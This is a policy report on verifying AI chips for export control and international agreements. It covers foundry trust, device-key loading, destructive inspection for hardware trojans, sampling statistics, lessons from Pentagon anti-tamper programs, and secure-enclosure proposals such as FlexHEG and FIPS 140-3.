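A foundry could make more wafers than the designer ordered, or record good chips as scrap. The extra chips might have sound governance features and still escape control, because no registry would list them. A verifier could look for them by comparing the foundry's output with the materials it uses and the number of chips that reach packaging. The verifier could also check supplies of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, since Koopmanschap and Barten name only three companies that make it. Small discrepancies would be hard to interpret, because some chips on every wafer really are defective.

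If a design calls for a tamper-responding enclosure, workers fit it during packaging. A faulty enclosure would leave the device key less protected once the chip reached a hostile holder. The verifier could open a random sample of finished packages, which would destroy them, but a small sample would be enough to reveal a widespread fault. If 5% of packages were bad, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% were bad, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. In a shipment of 100,000, that 0.1% is still 100 chips, so sampling protects against a compromised production line much better than against a few compromised chips.

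Engineers need deep access to a chip while they test it, and someone has to close that access permanently before the chip ships. A contractor who left it open could undermine firmware checks, metering and licences all at once. This may be the easiest of these faults to detect, because the verifier can check the setting on any chip it receives, although it still has to trust the circuit that reports the setting.

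### Loading the key

Key loading is a verifier's biggest concern. In the simplest arrangement, a computer on the test floor creates the device key and sends it to the chip. Someone could copy the key in transit without leaving a trace on the chip, so inspecting the chip later could not reveal the theft. The verifier might notice only if two devices responded with the same key from different places.

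If the chip generates its own key instead, the weak point is the maker's database, where an insider could register a public key that belongs to an ordinary computer. That computer could then pass as a genuine AI chip and send location reports from wherever it was. The maker could find such entries by comparing the registered keys with production records, if different people kept the two sets of records.

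The maker could also wait until the chip had left Taiwan and create the final key at a site that it or a regulator controlled. This would keep the key from the foundry and the packaging contractor. It would not repair an altered circuit, which could still mishandle the new key. Staff at the later site would also need a way to recognise a genuine chip that arrived without its final key.

Loading keys late would usually add a stop to a chip's shipping route, though perhaps not for licensed sales to China. The conditions for those sales, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, include a requirement that applies to every shipment "prior to export from the United States". Those chips therefore already pass through American territory, where someone could load or replace their keys.

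DMEA's method would suit key loading better than any other step. A stolen key leaves no trace in the chip, so a verifier has to rely on cleared staff, controlled custody and good records. The verifier would need to apply these controls to only one stage of production and would not have to find a trusted factory for the whole chip. If the work stayed in Taiwan, however, American inspectors would need the cooperation of Taiwan's government and the companies involved.

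### Can a foreign-made chip be credible?

TSMC's commercial incentives are a reasonable argument for trusting it. Its business depends on customers who send it their most valuable designs, and no smuggler could offer enough to justify losing those customers. Baldwin told the House committee that many American suppliers treated accreditation as a competitive advantage, which suggests that a reputation for security is worth money. But an employee with access to a key server may have quite different incentives from the company's.

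Open designs could remove some of the remaining doubt. Ansari reports that researchers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, two published designs for a root of trust, for the security processor that would enforce limits on an AI chip. Outside experts can search a published design for errors and hidden functions, but they cannot tell from it whether the foundry built exactly that circuit. Publishing the design therefore reduces doubt about the designer more than doubt about the foundry.

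The Pentagon relies on some foreign-made chips, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose function the buyer sets after manufacture. Baldwin told the committee that the two major FPGA companies were American but fabricated their chips abroad. She said most of the risk lay in the software loaded later, which the Pentagon could examine. Mak disagreed that this solved the problem. She said advanced chips in mission-critical systems had to come from a trusted environment, and that offshore factories did not qualify.

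Late key loading follows Baldwin's reasoning because it adds the sensitive part after the foreign factory has finished. The comparison with FPGAs is limited, however, because an FPGA's buyer supplies much of what makes it work, while an AI chip's root of trust is permanent circuitry that the foundry has already built.

Defense researchers have tried to get around this. Merritt reported in 2017 that the Pentagon was working on technologies to make any foundry a trusted source and hoped to use leading processes from several factories by 2019. Baldwin had described one approach, in which a design is divided so that different factories make different parts. Yet in 2024 the National Academies still found the Trusted Foundry sites far behind the leading edge, and said the program had restricted the Pentagon's access to advanced chips. This precedent is a reason to doubt that a technical solution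 for AI chips will come quickly.

State coercion is the strongest counterargument because it makes the foundry's commercial motives largely irrelevant. A government could order a company to weaken a governance feature and keep the order secret. Taiwan's government has little obvious reason to help smugglers deceive the US government, but a verifier planning for the next decade cannot assume that control of the factories will stay the same. The US government could put similar pressure on an American designer, and a foreign treaty partner would have no independent way to rule that out.

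Speier opened the 2015 hearing by describing an imaginary battle in the South China Sea in which the screens on an American warship go dark because the Chinese army hid a kill switch in a Chinese-made radar component five years earlier. A Chinese official could raise the same concern about a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan. Loading keys late or publishing the design would not rule out a hidden kill switch, because neither involves examining the finished circuit.

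Foreign fabrication is a tolerable risk for export enforcement because the likely opponents are smugglers and resellers, who have no influence over TSMC, and because the most exposed step can be moved or placed under stricter control. The objections to foreign fabrication are much stronger for an agreement between rival states. Each side would need to check the chips by a method the other also accepts.

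### What American production changes

To bring chipmaking back to the United States, Congress appropriated $39 billion in 2022 for domestic chip facilities and equipment, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC announced that TSMC's Arizona plant had produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At that time, such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

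This order of events is awkward for governance features. Fabrication in Arizona puts the printing of the circuit within reach of American inspectors and courts. But if the wafers return to Taiwan for packaging and the chips receive their keys there, the step most vulnerable to undetectable theft remains abroad. American packaging and testing could protect device keys better than American fabrication alone.

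The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects a subsidised plant in Peoria, Arizona, to package and test about 3.7 million units a month once complete. That total may include many kinds of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still see no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale or yield.

A factory in the United States is not automatically trusted in DMEA's sense. Semiconductor Engineering reported that Intel and TSMC were outside the Trusted Foundry program, although each insisted that its factories were secure. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*, written about two and a half years after the 2022 subsidy law, named a GlobalFoundries plant in Malta, New York, as the most advanced trusted foundry producing military chips at scale. It predicted that a separate government investment in Intel would meet only part of the military's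 need for AI chips.

American production would help an American regulator and might make a Chinese treaty partner more suspicious. Moving a factory from Taiwan to Arizona changes which government could interfere with the chips, but it gives China no new way to check them.

### The November 2026 Commerce rule

The Commerce Department already uses foundries and packaging companies as a checkpoint. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out extra checks for them. A few months earlier, Reuters had reported that TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC apparently had not known where its chip was going.

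The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the foundry or packager that wants to deliver them can show otherwise. An April notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) described three ways to do so, involving approved designers, approved packaging companies or "authorized" designers who met set criteria. Companies apply to BIS to join the approved lists, and a government committee reviews their applications.

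A stricter rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), foundries and packagers now need a licence to transfer certain advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. A designer can qualify as authorized only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS favours. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The rule also gives foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

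The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. BIS would therefore learn about the sale to the buyer in Johor before the chip left, unless the exception covered that buyer. Exporters also need a licence if they know that a data center anywhere provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. If the data center will not explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew.

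The designer check is well placed because nobody can produce an advanced AI chip without a foundry and a packager, but it has the same limits as DMEA's accreditation. The foundry identifies its customer largely from company records, so a convincing front company might still pass. The check also covers only the designer's identity, so an approved company could order a chip with no governance features. If Congress or BIS made such features mandatory, the foundry would be a natural place to enforce the requirement, since it receives the design before any chips are made.

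## Examining finished chips for hidden changes

A verifier who doubts the foundry can take a finished chip apart and compare it with the design. Unlike accreditation, this yields evidence about the chip itself. The method works fairly well on small chips from older processes, but it misses some kinds of changes, and every chip examined is destroyed.

Ordinary factory testing can't replace examining finished chips for hidden changes. In Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008), Dean Collins of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explained that manufacturers test whether a chip does what its designers intended. Extra transistors that stay idle until a certain date or event don't interfere with those functions, so the chip passes.

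### Taking a chip apart

A chip's transistors sit on the silicon, under many layers of wiring. Designers mostly build the logic from *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation. A foundry's library typically has a few hundred types of cell. Examiners check whether each cell on the chip matches the one in the design file, which the foundry used to make its masks.

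1. Technicians grind and etch the chip until the layer they want is visible.
2. A scanning electron microscope photographs the surface in thousands of small images.
3. Software joins the images and lines them up with the design file.
4. The software compares each cell with what the file specifies and flags any mismatch.
5. An analyst looks at the flagged cells and decides which are real changes and which are dirt or blur.

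Destroying the chip is hard to avoid because electrons do not travel far into the material, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. An electron microscope can image only the surface, so the laboratory has to remove each layer to see the next.

### Red Team vs. Blue Team

The main public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They had the design files and finished chips for four process generations, from 90 nm to 28 nm. Nobody can add a trojan to a chip after manufacture, so one researcher instead altered the design files so that they differed slightly from the chips. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

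Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the software found 37 of 40 changes. All three it missed were on the 28 nm chip. It also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000.

In 24 of the 40 changes, one standard cell replaced another. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for these 24 by generation and compares them with its own new method.

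| Process | Cells swapped | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

Puschner called the original results grounds for "cautious optimism", which seems right for the three older processes. At 28 nm, the team found only three of the six swapped cells. That sample is too small to estimate a detection rate, but the weaker result is worrying because Nvidia's H100 is made on a much newer process, labelled 4 nm.

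The Bochum researchers hoped that better microscopes and a clean room would help, since a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues improved the results using the same images. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the small vertical contacts that show up as bright dots. This found all six swaps at 28 nm with about a quarter as many false alarms as before. But on the 65 nm images, the software misidentified bright flaws as vias and raised thousands of false alarms, so the newer method still depends on clean images.

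### Changes that imaging misses

The planted changes were also easier to find than a careful attacker's would be, because Puschner's team did not deliberately choose similar-looking cells. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. The cells in most pairs were easy to tell apart, but five pairs in the 28 nm library and one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had matching via patterns. The method would probably not detect a swap within one of these pairs.

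Higher resolution may not solve this, because the resemblance between the cells comes from the library itself. The researchers think some microscope techniques could still distinguish such cells by revealing differences in doping, the chemical treatment that gives silicon its electrical properties, but they expect these techniques to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip. Earlier research also showed that changes to doping can alter a circuit's behaviour without any obvious change in the image.

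Imaging also misses changes in any part of the chip that the laboratory does not photograph. The Bochum team photographed only the lowest layers, so its results do not apply to changes in the wiring above.

Designers can identify the lookalike cells in advance and leave them out of sensitive circuits. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have very little effect on chip area or speed. A regulator could require this precaution for an on-chip governance feature if it set the rule before the design was final.

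### TRUST, IRIS and RAVEN

DARPA began working on the problem more than 15 years before the Bochum experiment. In *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, Collins (2007) assumed an adversary with the resources of a nation state and a modern chip industry. He warned that reverse engineering "cannot be relied upon" to detect unwanted alterations.

The TRUST program tried to make detection measurable. According to DARPA's *TRUST*, it counted any change to a chip as something to detect, malicious or not. Contractors had to report the probability of detecting a change and the probability of wrongly flagging an unchanged part of the circuit.

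Collins's slides show why both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are necessary. Suppose a chip has a million transistors, two of them rogue. One test examines individual transistors, finds one of the two and wrongly flags four good ones. Its detection rate is 50% and its false-alarm rate is four in a million. Another test detects only that an adding circuit of 2,048 transistors does not work properly. Its detection rate is 100% because the circuit contains both rogue transistors, but it also flags 2,046 good ones, about 0.2% of the chip, so an analyst would still have to search the whole adder.

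TRUST ran in three one-year phases, and with each phase contractors had to examine more transistors in less time, with a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms. DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008) describes a red team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a separate group that produced the test chips. It calls the goals "extremely challenging", partly because a laboratory could take apart only one chip and had to work through nine or more layers. DARPA's public summary does not report the detection rates contractors achieved, so the Bochum figures are better evidence of what the method can do.

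A later program, IRIS, addressed a problem closer to a treaty inspector's. DARPA's *IRIS* says the program aimed to work out what a chip does without destroying it, given only limited specifications. One part of this, determining how the devices on a chip connect, belongs to a class of problems with no known method that stays fast as the circuit grows. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reports that researchers there planned to supply about ten test designs over three years. DARPA now lists the program as complete but gives no results.

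IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, concentrated on speed. Its RAVEN program set out to image every layer of a 10 nm chip within a month. Even at that rate, one machine would take about 25 years to examine 300 chips.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they can image every layer without removing any. The best results come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. In ptychography, the sample moves in tiny steps through the beam, and a computer combines the overlapping scattering patterns into a three-dimensional image.

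Levi and Aeppli (2022) claimed in *The Naked Chip* that no "hardware trojan can hide" from a version of this technique. By then, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland had imaged part of a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution without cutting out a sample. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) later reported a record resolution of 4 nm, which is fine enough to show the smallest connections in a modern chip.

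The claim is much less convincing for a whole chip. For the 4 nm record, the researchers cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres across. A piece that size holds about 2,000 transistors at a density of 100 million per square millimetre, while an H100 has 80 billion. Cutting it out also destroyed the chip.

Few verifiers have a synchrotron, and laboratory machines perform far worse. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine at NIST that is 20 times faster than its predecessor. It took just over 10 hours to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm. The researchers first thinned the sample to six circuit layers, so this method was also destructive.

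They estimate that two hours would have been enough for comparable quality. At that rate, scanning one square millimetre of the same sample would take about 230 days. A leading AI chip covers roughly 800 square millimetres, so scanning all of it would take one machine about 500 years, and the resolution would still be far too coarse to show its transistors. Faster detectors will shorten this, but for now laboratory X-rays are practical for inspecting a suspicious spot rather than a whole chip.

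### How many chips to destroy

A verifier cannot install a chip that it has taken apart, so it has to examine a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose a fraction *p* of a large batch is altered and the verifier picks *n* chips at random. Each pick is unaltered with probability 1−*p*, and all of them are unaltered with probability (1−*p*)^*n*. The chance of picking at least one altered chip is therefore:

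*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the verifier destroys about $9 million of hardware before paying for any imaging. If only 0.1% are altered, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000 chips, which would cost $90 million. Even that is only 3% of the value of a $3 billion shipment of 100,000 chips, and laboratory time is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the destroyed chips.

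These figures assume the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the sample has to grow to 598 chips. That calculation works only if the misses are random, as they might be if dust caused them. If the alteration uses lookalike cells, the laboratory will miss it in every chip, and a larger sample won't help.

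How an alteration is distributed across chips matters as much as how many chips have it. If someone altered a mask and the whole batch was made from it, examining one chip is enough to find the change. In that case, it would make sense to spend the money on examining a few chips very thoroughly.

A more cautious attacker might alter only some wafers. The verifier could then test one chip from each wafer. At 60 large chips per wafer, a shipment of 100,000 chips would require about 1,700 samples, worth $50 million. The verifier could save most of that by using chips that had failed factory tests, since the same masks print both good and bad chips. This works only if all the chips on a wafer have the same circuit, and Collins listed checking that as one of TRUST's unsolved technical problems.

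Whatever the sampling plan, the verifier has to choose the chips itself, without the foundry knowing in advance which ones. If ten chips in the shipment of 100,000 were altered, a random sample of 299 would have only a 3% chance of including at least one of them.

### SHIELD's tiny authentication chip

DARPA also tried a cheaper approach to a different problem, counterfeit chips. Counterfeiters relabel discarded chips and sell them as new, and some of these chips end up in military equipment. In 2014 the agency announced SHIELD, a program to put a tiny authentication chip, or "dielet", inside the package of each component.

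The dielet was to measure 100 by 100 micrometres and contain a unique identity, an encryption engine and sensors that record tampering. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* says it would be too fragile for anyone to remove intact. An inspector would hold a probe near the component. The probe would power the dielet by radio and relay a challenge from a server, and a correct answer would confirm the component's identity.

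The engineering seems to have gone well. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, program manager Serge Leef put the cost at less than one cent per dielet, compared with at least 25 cents for existing devices. He said the teams had demonstrated the concept and were looking for partners to adopt it. He described two possible military users, a large contractor and a future weapons platform, but named neither.

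DARPA now lists SHIELD as complete. According to All About Circuits, part of it continued in a successor program on automated chip security, where Northrop Grumman and IBM planned to use SHIELD as the starting point for a cloud-based tracking system. That is a respectable result for a research program, but well short of the original goal of eliminating counterfeits from the supply chain. A price of one cent was evidently not enough for quick adoption, perhaps because manufacturers also had to change their packaging and someone had to run the readers and the server.

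A dielet's most useful property for AI chips would be that it works without the main chip's power, which would let an inspector identify the crated and shelved chips that location pings miss. But a dielet authenticates the package without examining the circuit beside it, so a foundry could alter an AI chip and still package it with a genuine dielet.

### AI chips and missing design files

An H100 is thousands of times larger than the chips in the Bochum experiment. If its 80 billion transistors average ten per cell, it has 8 billion cells. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, the software would flag about 2.7 million cells. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need more than 20 working years to check one chip. AI chips repeat the same blocks many times, so good software could dismiss many of these flags together. But the smallest process in the experiment produced the most false alarms,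 and AI chips use much smaller ones.

All of this assumes the verifier has the design file. Nvidia has commercial reasons to withhold it, and the US government would probably object to giving it to China. Without the file, a laboratory could compare sampled chips with one another. That might reveal a few odd ones, but it would not reveal a change common to the whole batch, which is what an altered mask produces. The alternative is to reconstruct the chip's function from images, as IRIS attempted, but no public result suggests anyone can do this for a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

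Even a perfect match with the file would show only that the foundry built what the designer drew. Puschner's team and Dorschel's both assumed that the design was trustworthy, which a Chinese treaty partner would have little reason to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests that international inspectors may need to evaluate the designs as well, then check a few randomly selected chips against them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that inspectors could take samples midway through production. The laboratory would then have fewer layers to remove, but inspectors would still have to check the layers the foundry added later.

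A more realistic plan is to examine only the root of trust and the circuits that enforce a limit. These occupy a small part of the chip, and the maker could disclose their layout without revealing the rest of the design, or adopt a published root of trust such as OpenTitan. The designers could leave out lookalike cells, and the laboratory could examine this small area on many chips. A clean result would be good evidence that the foundry had built the security block correctly. It would not rule out a circuit elsewhere on the chip that bypassed the block, so it would be much more useful to a regulator who trusts the designer than to one who does not.

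*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) doubts that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust, and warns that flaws in those features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A verifier would therefore gain most from examining the first wafers of a new design, while the maker can still correct the masks.

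## Anti-tamper protection in exported weapons

A buyer can still open a chip after it has passed every laboratory examination. The Pentagon has the same problem with weapons that it sells or loses. Since 1999 it has told its weapons programs to use anti-tamper protection, meaning hardware and software that slow attempts to take a technology apart. Public records describe the cost of this protection fairly well but contain almost no information about its effectiveness.

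### The 1999 policy

American weapons leave American control when they are sold to allies, stolen, or lost in combat or on routine missions. In 1999, the Pentagon's acquisition chief directed each military service to protect the critical technologies in these weapons. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a review for the Senate, anti-tamper techniques should delay or discourage attempts to reverse engineer a weapon or develop countermeasures to it, but would not prevent exploitation.

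Encrypting software keeps its instructions unintelligible until the system decodes them. A thin opaque coating on electronic components makes them hard to remove or dissect without badly damaging them. A weapons program can use both techniques on the same chip.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a follow-up review, sets out how a program decides what it needs:

1. The program manager, who runs the weapon's development, decides whether it contains any critical technologies.
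2. The manager identifies threats to those technologies, using intelligence on which countries could reverse engineer them.
3. The manager selects techniques to protect the vulnerable ones.
4. A team from across the department verifies and validates the result.

Program managers struggled with the first step, identifying which technologies were critical. A Pentagon handbook defined a technology as critical if its compromise would reduce combat effectiveness, shorten the weapon's combat life or significantly alter the program's direction. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another counted a whole system as a single critical technology, and the agency identified about 15 within it.

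Some managers erred by protecting too little. One told GAO that a weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technologies were classified, although the policy also covered unclassified technology. That program office estimated that it had lost 30 systems in military operations, and the Pentagon had reported that foreigners were trying to reverse engineer the technology.

An AI regulator would have a shorter list of parts to protect: the device key, the root of trust, and the circuits that meter or limit use. These parts are much the same on every chip of a given model.

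### What the programs paid

GAO studied six weapons programs in depth and published cost figures for several without naming them.

| Program | Cost of anti-tamper protection | Effect on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade that included a receiver | $31 million, or 10% of total unit cost | Not given |
| Program without enough money in its budget | $56 million, a 10% budget increase | Work waited for separate funding |
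| Program with a signed contract | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
| Program with two critical technologies to protect | $87 million, half of it for testing | Possibly five years to apply |

Program offices or contractors estimated nearly all of these figures. The Pentagon had not systematically collected cost data, and officials said anti-tamper costs were hard to separate from other development and production costs. The two 10% figures are not directly comparable, because one refers to the cost of the units and the other to a program's budget.

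The price depended heavily on how much protection the program wanted. In the third case, the contractor first estimated $35 million, and the program office cut this to $12.5 million by rejecting some of the proposed techniques. The fourth program's estimate comes to $43.5 million per technology. At that rate, protecting 50 technologies would cost about $2.2 billion, and protecting 400 would cost about $17 billion. Real costs would not rise in exact proportion to the number of technologies, but the size of these totals is why the list had to be shortened.

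The testing share is easy to overlook. Any estimate for AI chips that covers only the extra parts could miss half the development cost.

### Why late protection costs most

Physical protection affects a product's temperature, electrical behaviour and ease of repair. Early in a design, engineers can still move or change other parts to accommodate it. Adding it later means redoing finished work, repeating tests and retrofitting any units already built.

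Anti-tamper coatings caused malfunctions in two weapons programs. In the first, the team applying the coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the weapon, so nobody discovered the problem until just before production. The program office got a temporary waiver to test the weapon without the coating. The second program could not copy the techniques used on a similar weapon and tried a generic coating. When that failed, a national laboratory proposed a fix that melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a new coating that worked.

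Sometimes the anti-tamper technique was late. One program needed a technique to protect miniaturised parts. Researchers had expected to finish it in 2002, but by the time of GAO's review the estimate was 2006. Until then, American personnel would guard the system abroad and lock it in a protected room. Pentagon officials told GAO that such physical security can be less reliable than anti-tamper protection.

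Some programs postponed anti-tamper protection. One had just received approval to begin development when the 1999 policy came out. Its officials decided it was too late to comply, obtained a waiver, and planned to add protection only if the weapon was exported. That approach saves money, but it leaves the American version unprotected if an enemy captures it.

The timetable is a serious obstacle for AI hardware. Nvidia introduces a new chip generation roughly every two years, but one weapons program expected to spend up to five years protecting two technologies. Designers would have to know about an enclosure requirement before they settled the chip's packaging and cooling, so the first chips affected would be at least a generation away. For the millions of chips already in use, the choices are a protective case around the whole server or something like the Pentagon's locked room.

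### Uneven protection

By 2008, the Pentagon had added a website, an online course and a checklist. It still had no formal directive on how to carry out its anti-tamper policy, only broad memoranda that one service official thought managers might disregard. The memoranda also left key terms open to interpretation. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies as critical program information, while the Navy used that term for software and called the hardware "critical technologies".

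As a result, protection was uneven. One program office told GAO that it had found critical information in its system, while another service had identified none in a similar system and had no plans to protect it. GAO had reported a comparable case in 2004, in which two services used the same technology and at first only one protected it. An intelligence official speculated that an adversary could have learned enough from the unprotected system to compromise both.

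The Navy was building a database to catch such mismatches, but neither the Air Force nor the Missile Defense Agency was contributing to it. Definitions of critical program information remained a problem for years. Slides from an October 2023 NDIA conference show several Pentagon documents that each define the term.

Managers also lacked a way to decide how much protection was enough. Four of the five programs with experience making this decision found it difficult. Intelligence agencies sometimes gave the same program contradictory assessments of the threat, typically about a foreign country's reverse-engineering ability. Underestimating that ability leaves the weapon vulnerable, while overestimating it means spending money on protection the weapon doesn't need.

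Chipmakers could repeat the two services' mistake. If Nvidia used the same security circuit in an enclosed data-center chip and a cheap, unprotected gaming card, an attacker could study the circuit on the gaming card before attacking the data-center chip. A regulator would need to ask where else the maker uses a design, and none of the current American proposals clearly requires that.

GAO did not evaluate whether any program's protection was sufficient, and details of the techniques used on particular weapons are usually classified. The public therefore has no figure for how long the protection delays an enemy, which is its main benefit. Failures are also hard to discover, because an enemy who takes apart a captured missile has no reason to announce it.

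### Current rules for foreign sales

The Department of Defense's directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) cancelled the 1999 memorandum and remains the governing policy, last changed in December 2020. It defines anti-tamper as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information. It applies to government-run foreign sales, direct sales by companies and transfers of surplus equipment.

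The directive fixes part of what GAO had criticised. Each service must have its anti-tamper protection evaluated independently of the program that built it. The Air Force, which manages anti-tamper policy for the whole department, must compare plans across programs and confirm that a weapon meets the requirements before export. If the Air Force identifies tampering, the Pentagon's policy office can change its international policy.

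The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs government-to-government arms sales. Its 2005 memorandum, *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, reserves the American government's right to put anti-tamper technology in weapons it offers. Sales documents for equipment include a note informing foreign buyers of this.

Recent reforms aim to speed up sales, partly by adding protection earlier in development. Executive Order 14268 of April 2025 defined "exportability" as the process of building protection into American systems early in their development so that partners can buy them, according to IGCC (2026), a University of California research institute. The contracting-data site HigherGov describes a Pentagon program that pays for this early design work, including anti-tamper technology, to avoid costly retrofits.

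The Pentagon has also moved DSCA and DTSA, the agency that guards sensitive technology, under its acquisition office. Airforce Technology's *Pentagon consolidate DSCA and DTSA to speed up arms sales, boost industry* explains that DTSA could previously delay a deal at the last minute after years of negotiation, and warns that the change may also reduce outside scrutiny. The State Department plans to clear some shipments to highly trusted governments in advance, as ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* reports. Designing protection early is the right answer to the cost problem GAO found. But if officials review fewer sales one by one, the protection inside the weapon matters more, and the office now responsible for that protection also has the job of selling the weapon.

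### A secure enclosure for AI chips

The most developed proposal for protecting AI hardware in its holder's possession comes from the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) reports by James Petrie and colleagues. The reports propose placing a second, smaller processor between the AI chip and the outside world and sealing it inside a protective enclosure. As Ansari describes it, this "guarantee processor" would monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip, count the computation, and encrypt and authenticate outgoing data. If sensors detected an intrusion, the system would wipe its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

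In weapons terms, this is a tamper-responding package around a short list of critical technologies. Its main advantage is that engineers can concentrate their defences on one boundary. The rival design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, which leaves each block exposed. Ansari doubts that the planned 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against laboratory attacks. Space may be less of a problem than the power and design effort this protection would take, since the blocks would use only about 1% of an H100's transistors even if each were twice as large.

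The enclosure has its own weaknesses. An attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats all the protections on that chip, and nobody has published an estimate of how much performance the chip loses by routing all its traffic through a second processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and that reaching a high standard of physical security "could take several years". Their caution seems reasonable given the Pentagon's experience with coatings.

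### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, already provides a commercial benchmark for such an enclosure. These modules are devices or programs that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign. The standard, which NIST approved in 2019, has four security levels with increasingly strict physical requirements. A hardware module at Level 2 must show evidence if someone tampers with it. Level 3 adds a stronger enclosure and requires the module to erase its unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover or door.

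Level 4, the highest, is for places with no physical security around the device. The protection must surround the module completely and have a very high probability of detecting penetration from any direction. If it detects penetration, the module must immediately erase its unprotected secrets, even when the device has no external power. The module must also shut down or erase its secrets if the temperature or voltage moves outside its normal range, since an attacker might use abnormal conditions to make it malfunction.

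Companies can build to this standard. IBM sells cryptographic cards, used by banks among others, that met Level 4 under the previous version. But those cards perform a narrow job at modest power, while an H100 can draw 700 watts. Almost all of that power becomes heat, which must escape through an enclosure that also has to detect a hole made from any direction. The chip also needs very fast data connections to neighbouring chips. And because erasure must work without external power, each unit needs its own energy source, such as a battery that lasts through months in storage or transit.

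The manufacturer chooses the module's boundary. Nvidia could therefore put a small Level 4 module next to an ordinary AI chip, which would be much cheaper than enclosing the whole board. That would protect the device key well, but the wires between the module and the AI chip would lie outside the certified boundary. A regulator who required only "Level 4" might get this design, so the rule would have to name the parts the boundary must contain.

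### Tamper evidence backed by inspection

No enclosure will stop every laboratory, so the level of protection required has to depend on the opponent. Ansari sorts opponents into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs or reporting mostly attack software and firmware, and existing protections can largely handle these attacks. Well-resourced groups outside government can also carry out some physical attacks. For these two tiers, he argues, protection is good enough if breaking it costs more than complying.

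Governments with specialised chip laboratories are the third tier, and they can probably open any given chip. Ansari argues that such attacks don't scale to thousands of chips, and that for a treaty it is enough if they leave evidence that inspectors can find later. He considers supply-chain sabotage by states a more serious threat because it can affect an entire production run.

Inspecting a sample of chips can work well against large-scale tampering but, as with chips altered at a foundry, it is weaker against a few isolated cases. Inspectors who examine 500 of a data center's 10,000 chips have a 99% chance of picking at least one tampered chip if the operator has tampered with 100, but only a 40% chance if the operator has tampered with ten. This assumes that tampering leaves marks the operator cannot repair and that inspectors have a record of what each seal looked like when new.

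Timing is the strongest objection. An annual inspection might not find a broken seal until many months after the break, and a developer can finish a large training run in a few months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for Ansari's argument, sets its detection goals partly by how quickly a state could turn a given material into a weapon. An AI treaty that followed the same principle would need several inspections a year, which would raise costs.

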